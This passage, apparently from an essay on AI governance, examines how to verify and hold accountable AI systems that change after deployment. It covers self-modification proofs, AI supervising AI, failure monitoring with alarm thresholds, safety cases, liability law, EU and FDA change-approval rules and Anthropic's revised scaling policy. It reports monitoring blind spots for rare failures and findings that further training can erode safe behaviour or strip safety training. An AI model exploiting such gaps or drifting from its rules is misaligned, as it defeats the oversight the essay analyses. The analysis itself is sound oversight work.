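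Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises two objections. First, a finite system can still have far too many cases to check, as chess does. Second, although a checker can in principle verify any one finite system, no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite systems. The first objection is serious for any large model. The second matters little to a developer with one fixed system, but a good deal if the system might turn itself into almost any other.

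Another approach is to reject everything that a checker cannot easily approve. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in an operating system's core, works this way and rejects some harmless programs. This approach can exclude many safe systems. In his finite models, a rule admitting only systems in which the forbidden action never appears let in 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% when the systems were larger. A general-purpose assistant is even harder to fit to such a list, because people want it to handle requests that nobody listed.

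Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to give numerical guarantees. These guarantees depend on the model being accurate. An accurate model may be realistic for a robot arm in a cage, but for an assistant that can change what people want, the model would also have to predict those changes.

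### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to updates. He proves, under a few technical conditions, that if an update rule turns at least some safe systems into unsafe ones, no procedure can determine for every system whether the update will change its safety status. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

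His conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Suppose an update replaces every system with one that never responds, which counts as unsafe because users need an answer. This update meets the theorem's conditions, yet if a system is known to be safe now, its next version will obviously be unsafe. The only difficulty is with systems whose present safety is unknown. Other updates are harder to predict. For example, an update might switch on a dormant part of a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Today's version can be safe even though nobody knows whether the updated one will be.

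The theorem also doesn't apply when designers choose updates that preserve the property. The panel can revise the feed's weights forever without breaking v ≥ 5w. Designers could also let a system modify itself only when it supplies a proof that the property will still hold, and have a separate, fixed program check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the updates removes the obstacle, but says that such a system is no longer fully general. That loss of generality may not matter to an operator who only wants a useful system.

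He is also sceptical of using AI systems to supervise one another. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple checker can oversee a more capable system wherever proofs are available. His theorem about endless chains of supervisors also assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which designers can prevent. The dilemma remains for questions that proofs can't settle, such as whether an answer was fair.

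A more practical problem is that testing takes time. If it takes six hours and each day's version goes live immediately, the system spends a quarter of each day running a version that hasn't passed its tests. Operators can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the new one passes. That is much harder with a system such as Monolith, a recommender that sends out new parameters every few minutes. At one update every five minutes, testing each version with 3,000 trials would require about 315 million trials a year.

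Learning after deployment can quickly undo a verified property. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, a few rounds of reward for the task alone made some small networks break strict rules almost every time, so a test passed beforehand would have been useless afterwards. Großmann cites related findings about larger systems. Experiments by Han and colleagues (2025) suggest that departures from alignment can spread as self-evolving agents repeatedly adapt. Dev and colleagues (2026) found that removing safety training from openly available models is easier than increasing the models' biological capabilities. Engineers therefore can't assume that safe behaviour will survive further training, although these findings don't establish how often ordinary use erodes it.

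### When a certificate lapses

Advocates of the process view can reply that a fixed system's certificate also goes out of date, because it describes the system in a particular environment. Suppose a medical assistant fails on 4 in 10,000 ordinary requests but on 5% of requests about changing medication. In January, these requests make up 1% of the total, and the overall failure rate is about 9 in 10,000. By June, their share has risen to 10% and the failure rate to about 54 in 10,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

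A fixed system still has an advantage when the mix of requests changes. Its testers already know the failure rate for each kind of request, so they only need to measure the new mix. If the assistant had changed too, they would have to measure both the mix and the failure rates. But old results don't help with a kind of request that nobody made in January.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked guarantees for systems built on language models. One guarantee depends on a condition that held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. If users move from long paragraphs to queries like these, the guarantee covers fewer of their requests, even though the proof is still correct.

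Continuing observation can reveal such changes. Suppose the medical assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and reviewers check 1,000 of them at random. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they find one failure a day on average. An alarm set at five failures in a day would go off by chance about once every nine months. If the rate jumped to 1 in 100, the alarm would have a 97% chance of going off on the first day, but the assistant would have failed about 1,000 times by the end of that day.

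This is useful when failures are common and people can correct them, but much less useful for rare disasters. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, the assistant would fail about every ten days, but the reviewers would find a failure only about once every three years.

Safety engineers can organise such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In a dynamic safety case, they link each claim to something they keep measuring, and they review the claim when the measurement crosses a line set in advance. For the medical assistant, part of it might look like this:

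| Claim | Evidence at launch | What reviewers keep measuring | When they reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | 2,995 trials without a failure | 1,000 random requests a day | Five failures in one day |
| The tests resemble real use | A comparison with past requests | The share of each kind of request | Any kind doubles its share |
| No record leaves without a signature | A proof about the program that sends records | The program's code | Any change to the code |
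| Reviewers recognise failures | A second doctor's check of 200 answers | The same check every month | The doctors disagree about more than ten answers |

Operators can do all this for a fixed system as well. Großmann argues for continuous monitoring instead of one-time certification, and his argument also applies to systems that don't learn. But a fixed system can't correct itself when a claim fails, so its operators have to replace or withdraw it. Regulators may have to approve the replacement, although some approve planned changes in advance, which the next section covers.

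People may also want to change the claims. Suppose the clinic decides that the assistant fails if it doesn't mention a patient's earlier, contradictory wish. Reviewers can regrade a fixed assistant's recorded answers under the new criterion, but if the assistant has changed since it gave them, those answers are weak evidence of how it would do now.

Spizzirri proposes verifying the process by which a system's values develop, since people cannot verify a complete and final set of values. He suggests that Yao's hardness results arise because the specification is fixed, but does not settle whether an open specification would avoid them. The suggestion is doubtful because Yao's proof depends on how many inputs a policy can receive, and revising the specification doesn't reduce that number.

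Researchers would need separate tests for the signs of a working process that Spizzirri lists, such as responding to moral reasons and resisting drift. They would check whether the parts of a model that drive a decision respond to morally relevant features or only to features that correlate with reward. They would also check whether the model's representation of a concept such as consent changes when people challenge it, and whether reward-seeking is gradually coming to control how values lead to actions. Researchers can't yet do this for the most advanced models, and Spizzirri accepts that verifying an open specification is at least as hard as verifying a closed one. Even with better instruments, someone would have to judge whether a change in the model's representation of consent was learning or drift.

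## Holding a changing system to account

When the medical assistant's alarm goes off after five failures in a day, somebody has to act on it, but measuring failures doesn't determine who must act or what happens to them if they don't. Accountability means that an identified party must answer for conduct under a known standard and bear consequences. Defenders of fixed objectives doubt that a continuing process can provide accountability, because the party that has to answer may be able to change the standard first.

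### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the clinic's assistant, the actor might be the clinic, and the forum might be a health regulator that can fine the clinic.

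This definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. Publishing information isn't enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Taking part in a decision isn't enough either, because consultation comes before the act and accountability comes after it. The panel that votes each month on a feed's weights is therefore not holding the feed to account. It would be if the platform had to explain what last month's weights had done and could face consequences for a bad answer. Most proposals for continuing revision are about who takes part, so they still need to specify who must answer for the results.

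Consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still prompt a parliament to act. For Bovens, consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

A forum needs a standard to judge by, though Bovens's list of conditions doesn't mention one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a broader description by Olsen, who counts "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of accountability. Bovens observes that people adjust norms through accountability. A minister may change a policy after parliament criticises it, and parliament may change the minister's mandate. Revising standards is therefore compatible with accountability, but the timing matters.

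### A standard fixed before the act

Human researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented it in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that time, the invention might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the same system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

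Judging the invention by its results also leaves open when to judge it. It could count as aligned in one decade, misaligned in the next and aligned again after that. Großmann adds that harm is poor evidence of whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

When people reconstruct a system's target afterwards, they can use it to excuse the system as easily as to condemn it. For example, a clinic might want its assistant to "serve patients well", and the assistant might talk a patient out of a risky operation. If she recovers, the clinic can say that it always intended cautious advice, but if she gets worse, her family can say that the clinic always intended patients to get the treatment they needed. Both claims fit the original wording, so no result could have shown that the assistant had failed.

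Großmann's remedy is to settle the target before the act. Like negligence law, it relies on what was knowable at the time rather than what the developers actually knew. Otherwise, developers who ran no tests could plead ignorance of every defect. Under negligence law, they are held to what a reasonably careful person in their position would have found out.

The argument shows that a standard must exist before the conduct it judges, but not that the same standard must govern next year's conduct.

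### Judging each act by the version in force

Advocates of the process view can point to legal systems, which still judge people while revising their standards. For example, in 1947 a spinal anaesthetic contaminated with phenol paralysed two patients at an English hospital. The hospital stored its glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Anaesthetists learned of this danger only in 1951. In 1954 the Court of Appeal found in *Roe v Minister of Health* that the hospital had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said that the judges "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could expect a different result.

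The common law doesn't always work this way. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a woman whose friend had bought her drink, and it applied that rule to a drink served in 1928. Courts often apply a new rule to the case that prompted it. If a court did this to a developer, the developer could fairly complain that the rule was made after it acted.

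Long-term contracts are a better model. Suppose the drawings for a house specify 10 centimetres of insulation, and in May the owner and the builder agree on 15. Walls finished in March with 10 centimetres still comply, but walls finished in June must have 15. If the parties disagree about what the revised drawings require, an adjudicator can decide.

The same rule can apply to a feed. Suppose a platform promises not to recommend any post with more than a set number of predicted blocks per 100 predicted likes. The limit is 20 from March, 10 from June and 25 from September.

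| Post shown in | Predicted blocks per 100 likes | By the limit in force | By the June limit | By the September limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 15 | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| July | 15 | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| October | 22 | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |

The platform has never broken its promise if all its posts are judged by the September limit, because the July violation no longer counts, but it has broken its promise every time if they are judged by the June limit. Judging each post by the limit in force at the time is the only way to reach a verdict that later revisions can't change.

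For this to work, the platform has to keep dated versions of the limit and the feed. Nobody can identify the July violation without knowing what the limit was in July and which version of the feed chose the post. The platform also has to publish the date of any change to the limit in advance. Otherwise it could raise the limit on the morning it wanted to show a forbidden post, and every post would comply with the version in force.

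The platform also has to record its reasons for each revision, because someone should answer for the revision itself. If it raised the limit to 25 because hostile posts had become rare, a forum can check whether they had. Users should also be able to find out if the platform raised the limit because it kept breaking the old one.

Finally, whoever revises the standard can't be the only one who judges whether it was met. A platform that sets the limit, decides what counts as a block and rules on its own violations can always clear itself. The platform may still write the standard, since it probably knows the most about the feed, but someone else needs access to the records and the power to impose consequences for violations.

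Spizzirri's open specification fits these conditions badly. If a system's values and concepts develop through daily interaction, there may be no text to put a date on and no moment when one version replaces another. Engineers could save a copy of the model every night, but a forum could not read billions of weights as a standard. It would have to judge the people who run such a system by rules kept outside it, and these rules could change only at stated times.

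### The responsibility gap

A dated standard is of little use if nobody can fairly be held responsible for breaking it. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn after release create this situation. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

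Matthias then considers a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation. The operator made no decision that caused it. The programmer can't eliminate such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of their actions.

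One reply is that people still decide whether to release the machine and set the limits on what it may learn. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. Its maker may not have foreseen the gallop, but could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might hit someone, and could have capped its speed. Matthias concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. However, this kind of responsibility gives an injured person someone to hold to account in many of the cases that worry him.

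Matthias also dismisses statistical assurances, because good average performance doesn't rule out a particular error. But a standard can be statistical. A manufacturer might promise that passengers will wait more than ten minutes on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips. The manufacturer can then be held responsible for exceeding that rate, even though it couldn't have prevented the executive's wait.

The law can also make someone pay without finding them at fault. Employers commonly pay for harm their employees do at work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products placed on the market from December 2026. It requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. These arrangements compensate victims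 without establishing who is to blame, so a gap in blame may remain.

Accountability in Bovens's sense is still possible despite that gap, because an actor can be required to explain itself and face consequences without being guilty. Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers the last approach the fairest, but holding the whole organisation to account spares the forum from tracing every contribution. It also suits AI companies, where thousands of people may shape a model and some will have left before it does any harm. Großmann similarly argues that those who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or give them resources should remain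 identifiable and answer for the effects.

A fixed system poses some of the same difficulty. Matthias points out that even after a neural network's training has ended, people can only infer what it has learned by testing it. Learning after release makes this worse, because users and circumstances that the manufacturer never encountered also shape the machine. The more freedom a manufacturer gives its machine to change, the more the manufacturer should have to answer for giving that freedom.

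### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can approve a range of permitted changes together with a product, which allows the product to keep learning without regulators losing track of what they approved.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, as this check is called, after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

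If a provider documents that its hiring tool will retrain every month on new applications and stay within stated accuracy limits, the monthly retraining needs no new assessment. Adapting the tool to choose employees for dismissal would require one, because that changes the tool's purpose. Article 15(4) also requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This could happen if the hiring tool learned from the careers of people it had selected.

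These duties don't bind providers yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also leaves much of the judging to whoever revises the system. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, although public authorities can investigate and impose fines later.

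The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes more of the initial judgement itself. Since December 2022, a statute has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device uses the plan to describe the modifications it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

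The statute also prevents the baseline from drifting. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, manufacturers can compare the new device only with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes. Suppose equivalence meant equal accuracy and each plan allowed accuracy to fall by two percentage points. If manufacturers could compare each new device with the changed version of the last, accuracy could fall from 95% to 85% over five devices without anyone breaking the rules.

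Both systems show that a product can change and still be held to account. But they deal with changes that someone can describe beforehand, within a purpose that stays the same. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a device on scans from new hospitals, but it can't say in advance that doctors will change their views about which abnormalities deserve treatment. That kind of revision needs a new decision, which both regulators would probably want to see. The law is therefore a good model for updating a system's parameters, but a much weaker one for the continuing revision of concepts that Spizzirri has in mind.

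### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have also written standards for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

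Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the accompanying announcement. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for a single company to achieve.

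The company now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

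Critics object to the new terms and to the way Anthropic had presented the old ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, although it could always revise the policy. In a comment on that piece, one reader says Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote in the earlier policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They think the pledge still had value, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They are still fairly positive overall, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't have kept.

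In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. This is the problem of many hands again, and the obvious solution is to hold the company to its promises, whoever wrote them.

Anthropic does well at recording dates and reasons. Its public page has eight versions of the policy, from 1.0 to 3.3, and explains the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it reviewed its conduct against the version then in force and reported several shortfalls, including evaluations completed three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk, and the new version extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The extension may have been sensible, but the company that relaxed the rule had also written it, found the breach and judged the risk to be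 minimal.

Version 3.0 adds some checks on the company's judgement. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether each assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to risks that competitors would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body the company set up, must also approve. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. A third party also checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". Version 3.2, in April 2026, partly addressed this complaint by letting the trust request outside reviews and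 approve the reviewers.

Judging each act by the version in force doesn't answer the critics' main complaint. If no model had yet triggered the pledge, Anthropic didn't violate it by replacing it. But people value a promise to pause because it should hold when the company would rather continue, and the company could withdraw this one as that moment approached. The policy also allows a new version to take effect the day it is published, which gives objectors no time to respond. A pledge that nobody could revise would avoid this, but it might force the company to stop when stopping made the world less safe. A more flexible solution would require long notice, or the consent of an independent body, for any revision that weakens a safeguard.

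### A developer that keeps to its own standard

A developer can also keep its standard and give up its plans. Suppose a company intends to release a model in October, and its standard requires the model to stay reliably within what people have authorised it to do. The model doesn't do this in internal tests, so the company cancels the release, at some commercial cost. Anthropic, by contrast, changed a standard that it no longer expected to meet alone.

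Such a decision would be good evidence that an internal standard can restrain a developer, if the company had set the pass mark before it saw the results. It would be weaker evidence of accountability, because the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the outcome. If it had lowered the pass mark and released the model instead, outsiders would have needed an earlier, dated copy of the standard to notice.
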